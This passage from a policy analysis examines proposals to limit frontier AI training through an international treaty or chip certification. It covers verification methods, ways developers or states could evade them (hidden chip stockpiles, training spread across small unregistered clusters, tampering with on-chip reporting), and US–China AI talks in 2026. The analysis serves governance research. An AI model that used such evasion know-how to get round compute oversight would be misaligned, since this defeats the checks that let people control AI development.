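Any fixed limit on training computation, including the draft's, would become looser each year as training methods improve. OpenAI's GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 66 times the draft's limit. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could legally train a model as good as GPT-5 after 3.8 years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of annual efficiency gains from threefold to 60-fold. At 60-fold, it would take only one year.

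If efficiency tripled every year, less than one H100 could do the work of today's 16 after three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers in offices and homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

They would therefore ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable, though the earlier objections to research limits still apply.

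Rahman (2026) assumes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training methods would still improve by 50 per cent a year under such an agreement. Even at that rate, a model that complied with it would need more than ten years to match GPT-5.

Sudden discoveries are harder to manage than steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2. After such a discovery, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training limit for 30 days, or for longer with the council's approval. But this would help only if the technical body heard about the discovery before someone used it in secret.

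### Belfield's alternative: chips in return for compliance

Belfield proposes regulating frontier training instead of stopping it. His plan starts with national rules requiring companies to notify their government before any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Companies might later need approval, based on evidence that the run was acceptably safe. The threshold would rise over time so that the rules applied only to the largest models.

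An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's rules met a common standard. Like the IAEA, it would promote research and help countries share the benefits of the technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, because only those with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a unique number for every chip and a central registry, then add records of each change of owner and random audits, and eventually require security features on the chips themselves.

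Belfield's plan is easier to start than MIRI's, because the countries that supply chips could introduce it without China. They would also control their market more tightly than nuclear suppliers do. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country that wanted more chips could qualify for them, unlike the middle-tier countries under the American Diffusion Rule, which mostly resented their quotas.

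However, the offer of chips is least persuasive to China, where it matters most. China turned away most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell it, and will need foreign chips less as its own industry grows. A rising threshold also restricts only frontier models, so it does nothing to contain a fixed danger such as help with a pathogen. The plan is better suited to making the leading companies careful than to keeping their models' abilities from spreading.

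### Finding the chips

Either plan would need verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report, that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can train models across many small sites, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies insist on secrecy.

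Finding chips is the easier part. Scher and colleagues judge how small a cluster each method could help foreign inspectors find:

| Method | Smallest cluster for which it is very useful |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and power monitoring | 10,000 H100s |
| Physical inspection | 100 |
| Supply records | 16 |
| Whistleblowers | 16 |

These are estimates, and nobody has tested them in a real inspection programme.

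**Chip accounting** compares manufacturers' sales records with what each country declares. It can reveal that chips are missing even if nobody knows where they went, and it works particularly well for new chips because so few factories make them. It misses chips that smugglers have already moved through false companies. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and one million H100s have entered China this way. Governments could start the accounting now with existing records. The draft's timetable puts clusters above 10,000 chips under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, provided governments have prepared beforehand. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act could later show whether registered chips had moved.

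**Inspecting data centres** also works now. Racks of servers and their cooling equipment are easy to recognise inside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors also check for hidden rooms and ask the suppliers of other specialised components where their products went. Inspection misses sites that nobody suspects, and it shows only that the chips are there, not what they are being used for. Inspectors could instead have the chips switched off and make sure they stay off, which would be reliable, but the owner would lose all use of them.

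**Power monitoring** can point inspectors to a site. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling. Satellite images can show the substations and waste heat of such a site, and utilities can supply their records. The method already works for large data centres but fails for small ones, since 16 chips draw only about 11 kilowatts. Inspectors can also confuse a data centre with other heavy users of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

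**Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies** may be the only way to learn about a secret project on a military base. A large project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. The draft treaty would cancel contracts that forbid them to report violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Intelligence agencies can start immediately, while the protections for whistleblowers would need new laws. Nobody can measure how many projects these methods miss, because the missed ones stay secret. They would probably miss more as AI systems took over research, since there would be fewer people to recruit as informants.

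### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has found a data centre still has to tell training from ordinary use, preferably without reading customers' data or military secrets.

Under **network limits**, inspectors would allow only slow connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together normally exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so the owner could still run existing models but would struggle to train a large one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this method as promising, harder to fake than other general measurements, and probably possible with existing technology. But it has many drawbacks, and it might stop working if developers found ways to train with less communication. Watching internet traffic between sites is less useful, and Rahman thinks a determined developer could evade it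 too easily.

**On-chip reporting** would gather evidence of a chip's activity from the chip itself. In one proposal that Belfield cites, an auditor sends cryptographic problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. Later versions might distinguish training a model from using one, or disable a chip that was used to break the rules. The method misses unregistered chips, and an owner with physical control of a chip can try to tamper with it.

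On-chip reporting is not yet secure enough for a treaty between rivals. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that strong versions would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months. They kept that estimate more than a year later because they knew of no significant progress. Deployment would take about another four years if governments waited for new chips, or one to two years if engineers could adapt existing ones. Reliable coverage would therefore arrive three to nine years after serious work begins.

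**Re-running parts of a training record** would catch false declarations. The operator keeps the code, the data and regular copies of the model made during training. An inspector starts from one copy, repeats the work up to the next and checks that the results match. Suppose an operator divides its declared work into 10,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false. Inspectors who re-run 60 random segments, or 0.6 per cent of the work, have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. If only 0.1 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 6 per cent, but a fraud that small would hide very little training.

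Re-running the recorded work cannot detect work on undeclared chips. It also cannot detect work that the operator leaves out of the record, unless inspectors know how much computing each chip has done. Rival states would also need to re-run the work at a site that neither could use to spy on the other. Harack and colleagues describe a system that combines special verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They think it is not ready now but could be within a few years.

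Until such methods are ready, the draft relies on inspectors stationed at the data centres, with cameras and power measurements. If they cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must turn it off. A treaty signed now could therefore work, but it would be much more intrusive and expensive than one signed after several years of preparation.

### Hidden chips and scattered training

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. States might also refuse to count chips in military data centres. Even a small share of the world's chips could be dangerous. At the faster speed used above, 10,000 hidden H100s (1 per cent of the highest smuggling estimate) could take 77 days to perform as many operations as were used to train GPT-5.

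Scher and colleagues reply that intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre of that size. They add that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose its value if inspectors kept new chips from reaching it. Both replies are reasonable for a single large site, but they are weaker if the owner spreads the chips across many small ones.

Splitting the chips among separate sites used to make training impractical, because they had to exchange so much data, but that is changing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across several continents. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks AI computing is ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would require complete control of the world's computers. Rahman calculates that someone could exceed the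 MIRI draft's training limit by combining clusters too small to require registration. He extrapolates from experiments with much smaller models, so his figures are uncertain at the largest scales.

Rahman still thinks governments could make such training hard to hide. He recommends registering individual chips, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, encouraging whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. A chip registry would be especially useful against scattered training, which is less efficient and so needs more chips in total. The draft includes a memory limit, but Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expected registering the larger clusters to leave few chips unaccounted for. Rahman's results suggest they should reconsider that decision.

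Barnett helped to write the draft and Rahman works at the same institute, so neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, though both have a reason to stress urgency. A sceptic could accept their evidence and conclude that an expensive inspection system is not worth building if scattered training will soon undermine it. Whether the sceptic is right depends on how long the limit has to last. A system that works for five or ten years would be useful for a pause of that length, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

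### Models that already exist

The draft treaty would not withdraw any existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the weights of many were public. Even if the treaty took effect tomorrow, a criminal could keep using GLM-5.3 to build exploits. The draft would therefore do little about the hacking abilities that have already spread, though it could prevent worse ones.

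Scher and colleagues accept this because they are mainly concerned with systems that nobody has built. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. If a later model could, banning new training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how that model was used. Barnett considers that much harder because even a frontier model can run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to look for very small clusters. A government that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

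The draft's premise therefore has to be rechecked whenever a stronger model appears. This is difficult if the model is secret, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Scher and colleagues set their limit low partly for this reason. A higher limit would rule out fewer useful models, but it may allow a model that makes the agreement obsolete.

### Who would hold the power

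The agreement would give the United States and China a great deal of power. They could amend it without asking the other members, and they would decide whether an attack on another country's data centre had been justified. Because they decide by consensus, either could block a ruling against itself. Within each country, officials would track researchers and oversee the most important computers, and an authoritarian government could abuse these powers.

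Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by defining inspectors' powers narrowly and making their work transparent. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing for a country such as India or France, which would have to accept limits and inspectors with no guaranteed vote on the council.

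Neither the United States nor China has shown that it wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues say the political will did not exist in 2025, and outline stages through which it might develop. The two countries would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and confidentially tell each other each year where their data centres are and what their most important systems can do. Limits and inspections would come later, after the two countries had tested ways to verify compliance.

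Waiting for governments to change their minds is risky. Barnett considers a refusal to accept inspections reversible, but progress in training methods or the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He therefore wants governments to preserve the option of a ban even if they do not want one now. Tracking chips would be a fairly cheap way to begin, but it would not stop researchers from publishing better methods or companies from releasing weights. Governments would have to restrict both to preserve the option fully, and these restrictions are among the measures they are least willing to take.

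## US–China talks on AI in 2026

A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose could not start without the United States and China. Their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and their officials began a dialogue on AI. By early December, though, the two governments had announced no limit on AI development, no inspections and no binding commitment.

### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

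The Chinese Commerce Ministry said officials held the first session of the dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, chaired it, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Adding AI to the trade talks saved time because they already had senior leaders and a schedule. But a tariff dispute could now delay the work on AI, and trade negotiators probably know little about testing models or inspecting data centres.

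Later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington. The White House said afterwards that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, so it does not narrow the subject of the talks. The White House also said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

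The Chinese publication Caixin gives a similar account alongside Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), but adds that the dialogue covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Neither government described it as a negotiation over limits. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

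### What the incident channel could do

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

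The channel could be useful if an incident like the attack on Hugging Face hit a Chinese company. Chinese officials might take it for an operation by the American government. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that a company's test had gone wrong and say which machines to disconnect. The July attack lasted less than a week, so the developer would have to notice within days and tell the US government, which would then have to decide quickly to admit the mistake to a rival.

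An incident channel would help less with open-weight models. Their developers cannot see what users do with them, so the victim would usually be the first to learn of an attack. An incident alert also comes only after the dangerous capability exists. Defenders would gain more time if each government told the other when a developer first found such a capability in testing, but Bessent did not say the channel would be used for this.

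The exchange on testing could matter more in the long run. If the two governments ever wanted to forbid the release of models above some level of hacking ability, they would need tests that both accepted. Abiri argues that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

### Shenzhen: human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

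The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's foreign ministry used similar words but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The American and Chinese accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a rule for armed forces.

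Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. He spoke of "any military decisions", but also of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". A rule covering every decision would require a person to take part each time a drone selected a target, whereas a rule covering only the launch of a major operation would let a commander approve an attack and leave the drones to choose their targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even if they did, compliance would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not.

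Both armies also have reasons to interpret the rule loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

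The agreement would do little for nonproliferation even if both sides kept it, because it covers how the two militaries use AI and does not restrict who else can get it.

Trump made a broader announcement on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

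### After Shenzhen

The two sides had set the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, United Daily News reported, but no news report up to early December seems to confirm that it took place. Another working group created by the 2026 summits discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced this the next day (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). The lack of similar news about the AI session suggests a delay, but the governments may have met privately.

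Relations worsened within days. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry complained about the American rules on rented chips and about US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險* (2026) reports that the ministry said such measures departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

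Compared with the five parts of the nuclear regime, the two countries have very little in place:

| Part of a regime | Between the United States and China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rule | A spoken understanding on military AI, and a promise of "joint guardrails" |
| Controlled item | None agreed |
| Cooperation among suppliers | None; the United States restricts what China can buy |
| Inspection | None |
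| Penalty | None |

### A shared interest in stopping third parties

The United States and China may be most likely to cooperate against criminals and terrorists, who threaten both countries. Someone with an open-weight model could attack Chinese banks and power grids as easily as American ones, and a pathogen would spread across borders. Neither government has to give up an advantage over the other to act against such people. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar shared interest when they cooperated on the NPT.

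American and Chinese specialists have discussed this since 2019 in unofficial talks run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Four of them set out their views in a joint collection of essays. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes three measures:

- common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons
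- sharing information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as their prompts and likely aims
- emergency channels, so that one country can explain that an attack that seems to come from its territory was the work of someone else.

The guidelines are meant to prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restricted model in either country. This is a real problem for closed models, since blocking a request in America achieves little if a Chinese service answers it. A guideline about refusals would do much less for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

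Sharing information about attackers would work when they are ordinary criminals, and Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Such sharing is harder to imagine when one of the governments may be behind the attack, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. American officials would not want to tell Beijing how Anthropic detected that campaign.

The Chinese contributors agree that the two countries should cooperate but are wary of restricting the technology itself. Qi Haotian wants to start with small, specific projects, such as each country separately adopting similar safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. He opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion" and stresses that poorer countries need AI for their development. Zheng Lefeng goes further and wants cooperation between the two powers to lead to a multilateral nonproliferation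 framework under the UN. He writes that the aim should be to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, not to "constrain each other's AI development".

That distinction is workable for closed models, since a developer can deny access to terrorists without denying it to anyone else. But the only reliable way to keep a model's weights from terrorists is not to publish them, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A rule to keep models from non-state actors would therefore also restrict Chinese and American developers that publish their weights.

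Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough. He thinks AI and biology will be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because computers and laboratories don't need large, distinctive sites. That is true of running a model but much less true of training a frontier one, which takes a data centre that satellites can see. O'Hanlon also argues that such measures will probably work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and he even proposes that China and Taiwan find a political settlement.

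### China's proposed export controls

In mid-October 2026 China also proposed unilateral export controls on AI for generating malware and finding software vulnerabilities. These would be fixed-capability controls, and they could matter a great deal if they covered the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish.

How much such controls could achieve depends partly on whether they cover general models that are good at hacking or only products made for it. Controls limited to hacking products would not apply to GLM-5.3, which is sold as a programming model. If they covered every model able to find vulnerabilities, they would apply to almost all good programming models, and Chinese companies would lose foreign customers.

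The other choice is whether publishing weights counts as exporting them. An export licence normally names a buyer, but open weights have no particular buyer. American rules generally exempt published information, and the abandoned Diffusion Rule exempted open weights too. If China did the same, its controls would stop a company from selling a hacking model to one foreign customer but allow it to give the model to everyone. If China treated publication as an export, it could legally stop the releases that matter most without a treaty or American consent.

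The proposal had not stopped such releases by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model was still good at hacking despite the company's filtering.

### Obstacles to going further

The American chip controls are the most immediate obstacle. The rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent sees no conflict between restricting China's access to chips and cooperating on safety, and he may be right about an incident channel. Persuading China to limit its most advanced training would be harder while the United States was trying to keep it behind, because a limit could make the American lead permanent. According to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

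The two governments also blame each other's technology. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd. That is wrong as a general claim, because the hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign used Claude and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. But his worry about Chinese open-weight models has some basis, given what American and Japanese government testers found in GLM-5.3. Bessent concludes that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead, which is an argument against slowing down.

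The US and China also disagree about where to make any rules. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. He later said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He seems willing to make an arrangement with Xi but not to accept an international regulator. China prefers the UN. Its ambassador there, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in November that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, and that countries should not put up technological barriers or stretch the idea of national security too far (Elbalad News, 2026). The two countries could start an agreement without settling this, but they would need others to join later.

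Inspection would be even harder. In 2001 the United States rejected visits under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' secrets and its own defence work. Both governments could object to inspectors in their data centres for the same reasons, and the secrets there would be more valuable.

Some rules, however, could be verified without inspectors. If both countries promised not to allow open-weight models that score above an agreed level on a hacking test, each could check the other by downloading and testing new models, as CAISI already does with Chinese ones. This would detect a violation only after the weights were public, but it would show who had broken the promise and might deter the next developer. The same method could not verify a limit on training or on secret military models.

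### Pressure for stronger measures

Some of the people building these systems want governments to do more. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council the same month. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of "Superintelligence Strategy", published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence.

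These warnings are somewhat credible because the companies would lose revenue if governments slowed them down. But a Chinese official could suspect that the warnings are self-serving, since a slowdown that began now would leave American companies ahead.

Some pressure also comes from Congress, where Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Only a minority wants to go this far, and in early December Congress was working on tighter chip controls rather than a pause. The 22 leaders who signed the September call for control of frontier models did not include those of the US and China, the two countries whose cooperation matters most.

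### Do small steps lead to limits?

Supporters of the talks hope that modest agreements will make stronger ones possible. Qi argues that repeated practical work builds trust and procedures that an ambitious treaty could not create at the start. Officials who have exchanged test results know whom to call and learn whether the other side keeps small promises before they have to rely on large ones. Scher and colleagues outline a route to a treaty that starts with similar small steps.

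The record so far gives this argument only modest support. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it had no substantive result, according to Zheng. That November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an understanding Zheng calls largely symbolic. The two countries have since extended that idea to other major military operations, if Bessent's account is right, but the commitment is no firmer. The next dialogue came 28 months after the one in Geneva. At the rates measured in 2026, open-weight models could have caught up with the frontier three to seven times in that period.

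The Cold War is also not clear evidence that hotlines lead to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an emergency hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August. But they had been negotiating the test ban since 1958, so the hotline probably did little to bring it about.

A sceptic would say that small agreements can take the place of limits. A president can announce "joint guardrails", get credit for dealing with the danger, and face less pressure to accept inspections or slow his country's companies. A hotline may also make the race feel safer and so easier to continue. Bessent's account of Shenzhen fits this worry, because he praised the military understanding and insisted in the same interview that the United States had to stay ahead.

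But the talks would do this kind of harm only if they displaced limits, and neither government was offering any in 2026. Trump opposed new guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November, so his public position at least moved towards cooperation. A more useful test is whether the two governments take some easy steps: putting the military understanding in writing, naming the officials who will answer the incident channel, holding a practice alert, and running the same safety test on one model from each country. None of these steps needs a treaty or gives away much of military value. If the governments have not taken them after several more meetings, the sceptics will have the better case.
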